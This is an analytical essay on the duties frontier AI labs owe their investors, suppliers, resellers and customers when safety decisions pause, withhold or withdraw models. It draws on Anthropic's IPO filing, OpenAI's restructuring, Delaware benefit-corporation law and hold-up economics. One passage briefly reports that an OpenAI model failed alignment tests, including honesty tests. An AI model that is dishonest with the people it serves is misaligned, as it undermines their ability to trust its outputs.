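# What frontier AI labs owe their partners when they act for safety

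## Labs, their partners and the promises made to each

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Suppose one of these labs discovers that a model it sells gives usable help with cyberattacks, and switches the model off the same afternoon. A small firm's scheduling software for hospitals, which is built on that model, stops working, and the hospitals start calling the firm.

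The example is invented, but customers have experienced something similar. In the summer of 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its top models, and Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. Jan Karstens, chief technology officer of the automation company Avantra, recalled in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams that had planned for such a loss "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble". A government order caused that shutdown, but Anthropic has told investors that problems it finds in its own models could have the same result. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes its warning that new capabilities may be discovered only after release, with a "need to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant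 expense".

Labs have promised safety to the public, and returns, payments and working products to their partners. OpenAI's charter states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", a line quoted by Confino (2023) in *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A partner here is an outside party that has committed money, computing capacity or its own products to a lab. A safety decision is a governance or product decision that a lab takes, or says it takes, to reduce harm from its models. The definition includes decisions that labs only say are for safety because a lab that is short of chips or unhappy with a weak model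 could also call a delay a safety measure, and partners often cannot check.

### Who the partners are

Most of the available figures concern Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to list on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027.

Equity investors own shares in a lab, or notes that convert into shares, and they lose money when a safety decision lowers the company's value. Since Anthropic's initial public offering, this group has included members of the public as well as venture funds and technology companies. The offering and the private share sale alongside it raised more than $107 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026).

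Cloud and chip suppliers build data centres and order hardware years ahead, expecting the lab to pay for them. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion through 2033 whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*, which cites the prospectus. This kind of commitment, known as take-or-pay, protects the supplier in a year when the lab leaves capacity unused, but not if the lab runs out of money, and it does not oblige the lab to place another order afterwards.

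Resellers offer a lab's models to their own clients. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's Claude models through ordinary cloud accounts. They bill the client, keep a fee and pass on the rest. This channel brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. If a lab withdraws a model, the reseller risks losing its fee and its standing with clients, who may not care which company made the model.

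Business customers put models into their products and daily work. Nearly 12,000 organisations spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. It is harder to establish how badly a shutdown would hurt them. ITPro cites a poll of 500 US executives by the automation company Zapier, which suggests that 47% of enterprises would stop functioning properly if their main AI vendor shut off its service the next day. The executives were guessing about an event that most of them have never faced, so their answers should carry less weight than a record of actual outages.

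Governments also buy models, including for defence work, and they want uninterrupted access and the freedom to decide how to use the models. Fortune (2026) reported that the US Department of War said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models after a dispute over military use. If the department's count is right, a very large customer can leave within a few months. Unlike every other partner, a government can also give the lab orders.

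Some firms appear on this list several times. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, supplies it with computing capacity, resells Claude and develops rival models. Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". OpenAI's position is similar. Mint reported that Microsoft held a stake of about 27% in the company, valued at $135 billion, and OpenAI told prospective investors that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute". These overlapping roles complicate any rule about what a lab should tell its partners, because the early notice a reseller needs to look after its clients when a model is about to become unavailable would be just as useful to a competitor.

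### Which decisions reach which partners

A training pause affects suppliers and investors first, because no customer depends on a model that does not exist yet. On November 30, eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced that it had moved the early training of its next model from November to January. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei called the step proactive and acknowledged "costly delays" in launching models. Suppliers have reason to watch such announcements. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use.

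The partners affected first are not necessarily harmed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 8% after the announcement. One day's price is weak evidence, but it counts against the assumption that investors always lose when a lab slows down.

Withholding a release hurts investors who expected the revenue and customers who had planned around the new model. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Customers had to change their plans, but the products they were already running kept working. Labs can also release a model to only a few users, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon (Digital Journal, 2026, *Google restricts access to new AI model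 over safety concerns*). Unlike a full hold, a restricted release raises the questions of which partners get access and whether their competitors have grounds to complain.

Withdrawing a model affects resellers and customers first and most. Labs routinely retire old models, but they publish dates and name replacements. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), compiled on November 13, gave December 11 as the day OpenAI would end developers' access to the original GPT-5 models, and listed newer models to move to. A withdrawal for safety may come without a date or a replacement. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement schedules for Claude models, and a warning may have to pass through two firms before it reaches customers who bought through a cloud company.

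A use restriction, such as a refusal to let a model take part in certain military work, affects only the customers who wanted that use. A change of leadership matters most to partners whose investments depend on the lab's long-term direction. When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, it told Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in the company, about a minute before the news became public.

### Four sources of duty

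A partner's complaint that a lab owed it better treatment can rest on any of four grounds, some much stronger than others.

Contracts are the plainest source of a lab's obligations. If an agreement gives a customer 90 days' warning before a model is withdrawn, the lab owes that warning. But contracts do not bind everyone equally. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts Anthropic's fixed obligations to its suppliers with customers who can leave at any time. A supplier with a ten-year commitment can cite a clause and a sum, but a customer on a pay-as-you-go arrangement may have very little to cite.

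Fiduciary duty is the legal duty of directors to act loyally and carefully for those they serve, which in an ordinary company chiefly means the shareholders. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors would have breached this duty by rejecting Elon Musk's high offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner for a public forum. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit. Customers and suppliers are plausibly among those materially affected, but directors may weigh their interests and still decide against them.

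Public regulation applies whatever the parties have agreed. Securities law, for example, requires a company to disclose its risks before it sells shares to the public. Regulation can also harm partners, as it did when Anthropic's customers lost their models because of the order of summer 2026.

The last ground is fairness to those who relied on the lab. If a lab urges a start-up to build on its newest model, watches it do so for a year, and then removes the model overnight when a month's warning would have been safe, it may have treated the start-up badly without breaking any contract. The argument is stronger when the lab invites the reliance. The New Republic quotes Anthropic telling investors that individual users "seed adoption" which grows into use across whole organisations. A company that counts on customers becoming dependent has some responsibility for what happens to them. How much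 is a moral question, and courts will enforce only part of what the company owes.

### Notice, consultation and veto

Partners who object to a safety decision often ask for "a say", which can mean notice, consultation or a veto. Notice means the lab tells the partner about a decision before or when it takes effect. Consultation means the lab asks for the partner's view before deciding but is still free to ignore it. A veto lets the partner stop the decision.

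Promises of notice, consultation or a veto place very different burdens on a lab. Giving notice of a delayed launch is almost no burden. Giving notice of a withdrawal can allow a great deal of harm if the model is doing damage, because it keeps running during the notice period. Consultation takes time and lets commercial partners argue for their own revenue, though they may also know things the lab does not, such as which hospital systems would fail without the model. A veto gives the safety decision to somebody whose money depends on the outcome, and a lab that granted one could hardly claim to put safety above profit.

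Anthropic's share structure withholds that power from its strategic business partners. Most of them hold stock that carries no vote except where the law requires one. A single share held by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the directors. The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) concluded that public shareholders have "zero voice". That is a slight overstatement, since they have one vote per share, but they cannot outvote the founders if the founders vote together.

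A partner's power also extends beyond formal votes. Confino noted in 2023 that Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board but could still withhold the computing resources OpenAI ran on. A supplier in that position has something close to a veto if it is willing to use it, regardless of the governance documents.

### What a safety policy is

A safety policy is a lab's published set of rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The lab describes a dangerous capability in advance, such as the ability to give serious help in making a biological weapon. It then tests its models for that capability and commits to stronger protections once a model has it.

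A lab normally writes and interprets its own safety policy and can rewrite it, and no partner signs it. The first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, promised that Anthropic would pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, recounts how Version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced that promise with goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. If a partner wrote a safety policy into a contract, it would bind both sides. Without such a clause, a customer who relied on the policy to keep dangerous models off the market has no contractual claim when the lab loosens it.

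The policy gives partners some warning, since a supplier who has read that a lab may hold back a model cannot be wholly surprised when it does. But the warning is vague. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic told investors that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and nobody outside the company can predict when one of those calls will hold back a model.

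### Where the views divide

One view is that the mission comes first because partners accepted it when they invested, having read the charter or had the chance to. Another is that labs owe warning and continuity to partners who have committed heavily, whatever the charter says. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school expressed the intuition behind this second view when she told Confino how unusual it was for those who supply so much capital to have no "degree of voice or control or oversight" over it.

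People also disagree about whether the two promises conflict as much as this suggests. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that they largely do not, because businesses want models that are easy to control and understand. On this view, looking after customers helps pay for safety. Others expect the money to weaken the mission. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press, in the article that La Nación carried, that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

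Much of this disagreement depends on facts. One is what partners knew when they committed themselves. Anthropic gave investors 93 pages of risks, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, but a small software firm that signed up for access two years earlier had no such document. Another is how much damage a sudden decision does, and whether a partner could have protected itself at little expense by keeping a second supplier ready, as the teams that barely noticed the summer shutdown seem to have done. It also matters whether advance warning makes a safety measure less effective, which will depend on whether the model is already in use. The last question is whether reliance on partners changes what labs decide. This is the hardest to observe from outside, because labs announce the pauses they make but seldom the ones they considered and dropped.

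## The view that the mission comes first because partners agreed to it

When OpenAI first took money from investors, in 2019, it had them sign agreements accepting that they might lose some or all of it for the sake of the company's mission. On the view that the mission comes first, most complaints from these investors would fail, because they knew that safety could override profit, could have invested elsewhere, and accepted the risk for the chance of very large gains. If the lab later holds back a model and its investors lose money, it breaks no promise, because it told them this might happen.

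The argument's strength depends on what each partner agreed to, so it matters what they signed or had the chance to read. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put a lot in writing.

### OpenAI's early warnings

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and published its Charter in April 2018, before it had any investors. Besides the line about a fiduciary duty to humanity, the Charter says that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Few investors would welcome this commitment, because a company that kept it would give up the market they had paid to enter.

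In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit partnership under the non-profit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. OpenAI said in its announcement that investors and employees signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the partnership, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including when to pay investors.

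The operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the subsidiary in which Microsoft held its interest, similarly warned investors that the company had no obligation to make a profit and advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft also accepted the AGI clause, which would change its rights once AGI was declared.

Investors learned from these warnings that the company might choose to earn less than it could, and why. That goes well beyond the usual statement that a business may fail. Anyone who signed on those terms has a weak complaint when the company chooses to earn less.

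The donation line supports this view less than it seems to, though. People don't invest $13 billion as a gift, and a cap of 100 times the original stake makes sense only if they hope for large profits. The line was a warning about how the investment might turn out, and it left investors' contractual rights unchanged. OpenAI could disappoint investors for the sake of the mission, but it could not ignore their contracts.

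### The 2025 restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept a stake of about 26%, slightly smaller than Microsoft's. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. Both let it proceed on conditions, which Delaware set out in a statement of no objection and California in a memorandum of understanding.

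On safety and security questions, the conditions require OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary law for PBCs, which requires directors to balance several interests and still governs the board's other decisions.

Suppose the board is deciding whether to hold back a model that a cloud company has already promised to its clients. The directors could count the cloud company's losses as a reason to release the model under ordinary law, but not under the attorneys general's terms unless those losses bear on the mission. Sometimes they will, because switching off a model without warning can hurt patients if hospitals depend on it, and even a board that considers only safety has to take that into account.

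The Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the foundation and not the company, reviews OpenAI's safety practices. It can require protective measures, including halting a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board, so he is not also a director who answers to shareholders. The terms specify halting a release, so if a model is already running in customers' products, the committee would have to rely on its broader power to require protective measures.

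OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance. The terms do not require the same notice to suppliers or customers, however much they have committed. Someone who holds that the mission comes first will find this reasonable, because the attorneys general represent the public that the charity exists to serve, and partners can bargain for notice in their own contracts.

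A bigger problem for the argument from consent is that the terms can change. Fortune (2026) quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI, struggling to list its shares at a good price, asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement. OpenAI has already dropped the profit cap that its first investors accepted. Few investors had reason to object, because the change favoured them, but it shows that the terms partners agreed to may not describe the company a few years later.

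### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic built its mission into its share structure. Its registration statement, filed on October 26, 2026, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of stock. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds details about who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Voting rights | Claim on the company's value |
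| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One vote per share, with at most 49.9% of the total on general matters | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
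| N | Mainly strategic partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The trust and the co-founders therefore choose the board between them. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so chief executive Dario Amodei cannot use it alone. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share follows the split of the Class A votes. Public shareholders would then decide the matter, which is about the only way they could win a contested vote while the founders' share exists.

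That share can expire. If fewer than three founders remain in their company for 90 days in a row, Anthropic redeems the Class F and Class E shares without payment 450 days later, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Class A shareholders would take over the founders' votes, but only slowly. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, says the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it hard to replace many directors at once. The trust's share has no expiry date, so even then the public would elect only a minority of the board.

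Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust to give directors the right incentives to balance shareholders' money against the public benefit "at key junctures", when the consequences would reach far beyond Anthropic. The trustees do not run the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, but they can replace the directors who could.

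It is less clear how independent the trust would be in a real dispute. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and considers the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". The membership partly supports his view. Lichtenberg lists the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist, with one seat empty. They are serious people, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety.

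When Anthropic set up the trust, it originally protected investors by letting a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Those early investors therefore agreed to put the mission first, but only with the option of overriding the trustees.

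The strategic partners most likely lack a vote because of their overlapping roles, since a voting supplier could favour directors who would buy more capacity or release models sooner. Competition law is another possible reason. Britain's competition regulator examined Google's investment in 2024 and concluded that it had not given Google material influence over Anthropic, which would have been harder to conclude if Google had held votes. Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares once the partner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, which suggests that Anthropic is concerned with who holds the vote.

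### What Anthropic told buyers

Anthropic warned investors in the filing that pursuing the public benefit could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, at a near-term cost to shareholders, NDTV Profit reports. It also said that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's account. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's statement that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to stockholders.

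In June, before any of this was public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the PBC structure could lead some investors to pay less for the shares. There was little sign of that in November, when Anthropic marketed the shares at $70 to $78 and sold them at $83, with orders for nearly seven times the number available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. The offering closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) reported that it covered 1.127 billion Class A shares, including 147 million that the underwriters had an option to buy. At the offer price, the total comes to about $93.5 billion.

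The final prospectus kept the arrangement described in the October filing. The Lebanese news site Libnanews reports that the founders' share keeps the same weight no matter how many new shares Anthropic issues.

The best evidence for the consent argument is a private sale of $26 billion in shares alongside the offering. Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD took part, and Nvidia was to buy $10 billion. All four are suppliers with large legal departments, and Anthropic had published its warnings weeks before. If any of them complains next year that a safety decision lowered the value of those shares, Anthropic can fairly reply that the warnings were public when they bought.

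But a high price does not show what buyers believed they were accepting. They may have read the warning and judged the risk worth taking, or they may have assumed that Anthropic would never do anything very expensive for safety. Thezvi thinks the filing encouraged that assumption by "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety", and reads it to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. Amodei sounded firmer on the day trading began. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his promise to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and not to bend to business pressure. By then Anthropic had set the price, and buyers in the offering had committed their money.

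The general warning still covers them, but a company that wants to rely on its partners' consent should be at least as frank before the sale as after it.

### What Delaware law asks of directors

Directors have legal protection besides consent. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and the state's corporation statute would shield many safety decisions even if no investor had read about the mission.

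Section 362 defines a PBC as a for-profit corporation that names a specific public benefit in its founding certificate. Section 365 requires the board to balance that benefit against the interests of stockholders and others affected, but it does not set how much weight each should get. One board could give up a billion dollars of revenue to avoid a serious risk, another could accept the same risk for the same revenue, and both might have met their legal duty.

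Courts will rarely review the merits of such a decision. Section 365 treats directors as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if they informed themselves, had no conflict of interest, and did not decide in a way that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A lab might, for example, switch off a model on the afternoon it discovers that the model helps with cyberattacks. If the directors saw the test results and gained nothing personally, a stockholder who sued them over lost revenue would almost certainly lose.

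It is hard to allege that a safety decision involved a conflict of interest. Each of Anthropic's founders holds more than 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, but under a 2020 amendment, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict. A founder who delays a profitable model is also acting against their own financial interest, at least in the short term. A conflict would be easier to allege if a founder released a risky model.

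Section 367 limits who may sue to enforce the balancing duty. In a private company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore greatly lowered the threshold, to about 24,100 shares at the offer price. OpenAI is still private. Microsoft's $135 billion stake implies a valuation of roughly $500 billion, so 2% would cost about $10 billion, which leaves very few possible plaintiffs.

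Customers and suppliers cannot bring this kind of claim, although the statute requires directors to consider people like them. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because the company's conduct affects that person or because the person has an interest in the public benefit. A start-up that loses its product overnight can argue that Anthropic's board should have considered its interests, but it cannot sue on that basis unless it owns enough stock. Amazon, which is also a supplier, can meet the threshold only because it is a shareholder.

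The same rules also protect a board that does too little for safety. Members of the public cannot sue under these sections when a lab releases something dangerous, and shareholders seldom have a financial reason to. The law lets directors put the mission first but does very little to make them do it. OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general goes further, because it restricts what directors may consider and keeps the company under public officials' oversight. Anthropic was never a charity, so it had no charitable assets for an attorney general to protect.

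### What partners did not agree to

Someone who agrees to a mission has not agreed to everything a company might do in its name. An investor who accepts that safety may delay a model has also accepted the loss that comes with the delay. She has not agreed that the lab may lie to her about the reason, or that it may tell one favoured partner about the delay a week early and let that partner sell its shares.

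A fair test for excusing a harm to partners is whether the safety measure required it. Suppose two labs withdraw the same dangerous model on the same day. One gives its customers a safer replacement and lets them export their work, while the other closes their accounts and stops answering email. The mission explains why both labs' customers lost the model, but not why the second lab's customers also lost their files.

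Defenders of the mission-first view reasonably reply that safety decisions are often urgent, and that if partners can challenge every detail afterwards, a lab's lawyers will slow down the next decision. This is a good reason to judge labs by what they knew at the time and to forgive honest mistakes, but it does not excuse a lab that had months to prepare for a withdrawal and never made a plan.

The argument from consent is also much weaker for customers than for investors. OpenAI's 2019 agreements bound the people who signed them, and Anthropic addressed its prospectus to people buying shares. A hospital software firm that used Claude through an Amazon account neither signed such an agreement nor bought shares. It may have accepted terms of service that allow the lab to withdraw the model. If so, those terms govern what it can claim. But accepting a standard form is very different from agreeing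 to lose money for the benefit of humanity, and the lab's charter adds little to those terms.

The mission changes almost nothing about what a lab must pay its suppliers. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI over terms running into 2029. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the expected SpaceXAI bill at about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity. The Los Angeles Times counts both among the take-or-pay deals that Anthropic cannot cancel. If Anthropic paused training for a month to fix a safety problem, it would still owe that month's bill.

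A lab's founding certificate and share classes govern relations among its directors and stockholders. A supplier does not lose its contract rights because the customer's certificate states an admirable purpose. The directors might decide that safety is worth breaking a contract for, and section 365 might well protect them from stockholders who object, but the company would still owe the supplier damages unless the contract excused the breach. Anyone who wants payments to stop during a safety pause has to negotiate that before signing.

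### Musk v. Altman

If partners are bound by a mission they accepted, the lab ought to be bound by it as well. Elon Musk tried to hold OpenAI to its mission. He helped found the lab in 2015 and left its board in February 2018, two months before it published its Charter. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and others, claiming that he had given about $38 million to a charity whose leaders then used it to build a business for private gain.

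Musk's main claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning OpenAI had misused money given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning the defendants had kept gains that were not fairly theirs. He also accused Microsoft of helping. In January 2026 his lawyers estimated the gains at up to $134 billion. OpenAI denied that it had broken any commitment to him, and said Musk himself had supported a for-profit arm and had wanted to control it.

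The trial ended in May 2026 with a finding that Musk had sued too late. Time limits for lawsuits generally run from when the person suing knew, or should have known, of the wrong, and OpenAI had announced its capped-profit structure five years before he sued. A lab can point to this kind of publicity to argue that its investors knew what they were buying, and the same publicity makes it harder for an early supporter to say that he found out only recently.

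Because the case was decided on timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the purpose Musk gave the money for, or whether a founder's assurances about a mission can create a trust that a donor can enforce.

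## The view that heavily invested partners are owed warning and continuity

A prospective partner that dislikes a lab's warnings can walk away before it commits anything. A year later, it may have written software around one model, trained its staff and signed clients of its own, and it would lose most of that work by leaving. People who think labs owe such partners warning and continuity base their view on how much harder it has become to leave. They can accept that safety comes first and still object when a lab encourages a firm to depend on it, then cuts the firm off as if it were a new partner.

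Their argument is partly economic, about what partners will build if they expect sudden decisions, and partly moral, about what a lab owes to those it has led to rely on it.

### How an investment traps a partner

A relationship-specific investment is spending that loses much of its value if the relationship with one particular partner ends. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used the example of a printing press to explain the danger. The owner installs the press for one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. It costs $4,000 a day to finance and $1,500 to run, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher nearby would pay $3,500 a day, and the press would be worth $1,000 a day if moved elsewhere.

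Before buying the press, the owner could have refused any offer below $5,500. Once the press is in place, the publisher can claim hard times and offer slightly more than $3,500. The owner must pay the $4,000 whether or not the press runs, so accepting is the best option, even though it means losing almost $2,000 a day.

Economists call this the hold-up problem. One side waits until the other has made an investment it can't recover, then demands better terms. The press owner can do this too, because a daily newspaper cannot miss an edition. The owner can threaten to stop printing, or pass off a price rise as the cost of repairs. Klein and colleagues note that such excuses are hard to disprove in court.

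A perfect contract would prevent all this, but nobody can write one. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) assumes that specifying every eventuality is impractical, so the parties leave gaps and renegotiate later. The owner of an asset then has an advantage, because an owner can stop others from using it.

In their example, a chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine worth 240 to one rich customer on a yacht. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree before he earns anything. An equal three-way split would give him only 80, so he doesn't learn the cuisine. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef can replace the skipper and bargain with the customer alone. Splitting equally with the customer gives him 120, which makes the training worthwhile.

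A lab that runs its models on computers it controls can shut people out. Klein and colleagues expected firms in this kind of relationship to merge, but a hospital software company cannot buy Anthropic, so it has to depend on how the lab behaves after the contract is signed. The economist Oliver Williamson centred his work on that period. In his lecture on the Nobel Prize (2018) website, he describes his approach as concerned with governing contracts after the parties have made them.

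The size of an investment is a poor guide to how exposed a partner is. A cloud company may spend billions on a data centre for one lab, but if the chips can run another lab's models, it can recover much of the money. A start-up may have spent only $200,000, all of it on software and tests that work with a single model. Relative to its size, the start-up may have more to lose and so be the more heavily invested partner.

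### A reseller's decision

Suppose a reseller must spend 100 to build a product on one model and expects 150 in revenue after paying the lab's fees. If all goes well, it makes 50. Without the model, the product is worthless.

After the reseller has spent its 100, the lab could raise its fees by 70. The reseller would then take in only 80, but it would get nothing if it stopped, so it would pay the higher fees and lose 20 overall. If the two sides renegotiated the whole bargain and split the 150 equally, as in Hart and Moore's example, the reseller would get 75. If a cloud company between them could also block the deal, a three-way split would leave the reseller with 50. A reseller that expects any of these outcomes won't invest the 100.

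A genuine safety withdrawal has a different motive, since the lab also gives up revenue, but the reseller loses just as much. Suppose the reseller sees a 40% chance that the lab will withdraw the model before any revenue arrives. A notice period would let the reseller save 40 of the 100, perhaps by moving part of its software to another model and keeping clients who would have left after an outage.

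| What the reseller can count on | Result if the model stays (60%) | Result if the lab withdraws it (40%) | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No notice | +50 | −100 | −10 |
| Notice that saves 40 | +50 | −60 | +6 |
| No notice, but 20 spent on a backup that saves 40 | +30 | −80 | −14 |
| A full refund of the 100 | +50 | 0 | +30 |

The reseller invests if it will get notice and stays out otherwise. If p is the chance of withdrawal and r is the amount it can recover, it invests when its expected return, (1 − p) × 150 + p × r, is greater than 100. If it can recover nothing, the chance of withdrawal must be below one in three. If it can recover 40, that limit rises to about 45%.

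Few customers would put the risk anywhere near 40%, but much smaller risks can deter a firm with thin margins. If the reseller expected revenue of only 110, a 9% chance of sudden withdrawal would be enough to stop it from investing. The same notice period would raise that limit to about 14%.

A full refund looks even better for the reseller, but it would make it careless. The reseller would go ahead even if it thought withdrawal was 95% likely, because it could gain 50 and lose nothing. The 100 spent on the product would then almost certainly be wasted. Partial protection still gives the reseller a reason to choose its projects carefully and to keep its software easy to move.

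A lab could also withdraw the model at once and pay the reseller instead of giving notice. Any payment over 25 would keep the investment worthwhile, and the dangerous model would not have to keep running. But a payment due only on withdrawal makes every withdrawal more expensive, and a lab with thousands of customers might hesitate when it should act. A discount of slightly more than 10 at the start would encourage the reseller to invest just as much, and it would not affect the later decision to withdraw because the lab would already have paid it.

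Labs have selfish reasons to treat partners well even when no contract requires it. Klein and colleagues argue that a firm keeps its word when the future business it would lose by cheating is worth more than what it would gain. This incentive protects a partner that spends millions a year, or one whose treatment other customers are watching, much more than it protects a small firm that the lab hardly notices or any partner whose relationship with the lab is about to end.

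Reputation also depends on outsiders being able to tell a real safety decision from an excuse. A lab that withdrew a cheap model "for safety" and offered a more expensive replacement would look much like the press owner with the unexplained repair bill. This is a good economic argument for giving reasons, because a lab that explains what it found, as far as it safely can, makes it harder for itself or anyone else to use safety as a cover for a price rise.

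### Expectations and promises

This view fits well with the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's account of promises, which concerns what we owe people after deliberately leading them to expect something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) gives his main rule, Principle F. Roughly, if A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be sure of it, and both understand what is going on, then A must do it unless B releases A or A has a "special justification".

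Preventing serious harm surely justifies breaking a promise of notice. If a lab has promised 90 days' notice and then finds that its model is helping people break into hospital networks, it may switch the model off that day. But this exception, like the lab's mission, excuses only what the emergency requires.

Labs rarely promise that a particular model will stay available, so Scanlon's Principle F often won't apply. His other principles cover people who create expectations without promising anything. *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023), a set of Pomona College course notes, explains that under these principles the person who created the expectation can either warn the other that it is mistaken or make good the loss. This suits most dealings between labs and customers. A lab that encouraged a start-up to build on its model has no duty to run the model forever, but it should warn the start-up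 in time or help cover its losses.

The timing of the warning matters. Some philosophers, including Neil MacCormick and Peter Singer, think the only duty that comes with a promise is to prevent the harm that reliance would cause. On this view, the person who made the promise can meet that duty with a warning, provided it comes before the other person acts. A general caution at the time of sale is early enough for a customer that has not yet built anything, but one that has already built its product needs a warning in time to limit its losses.

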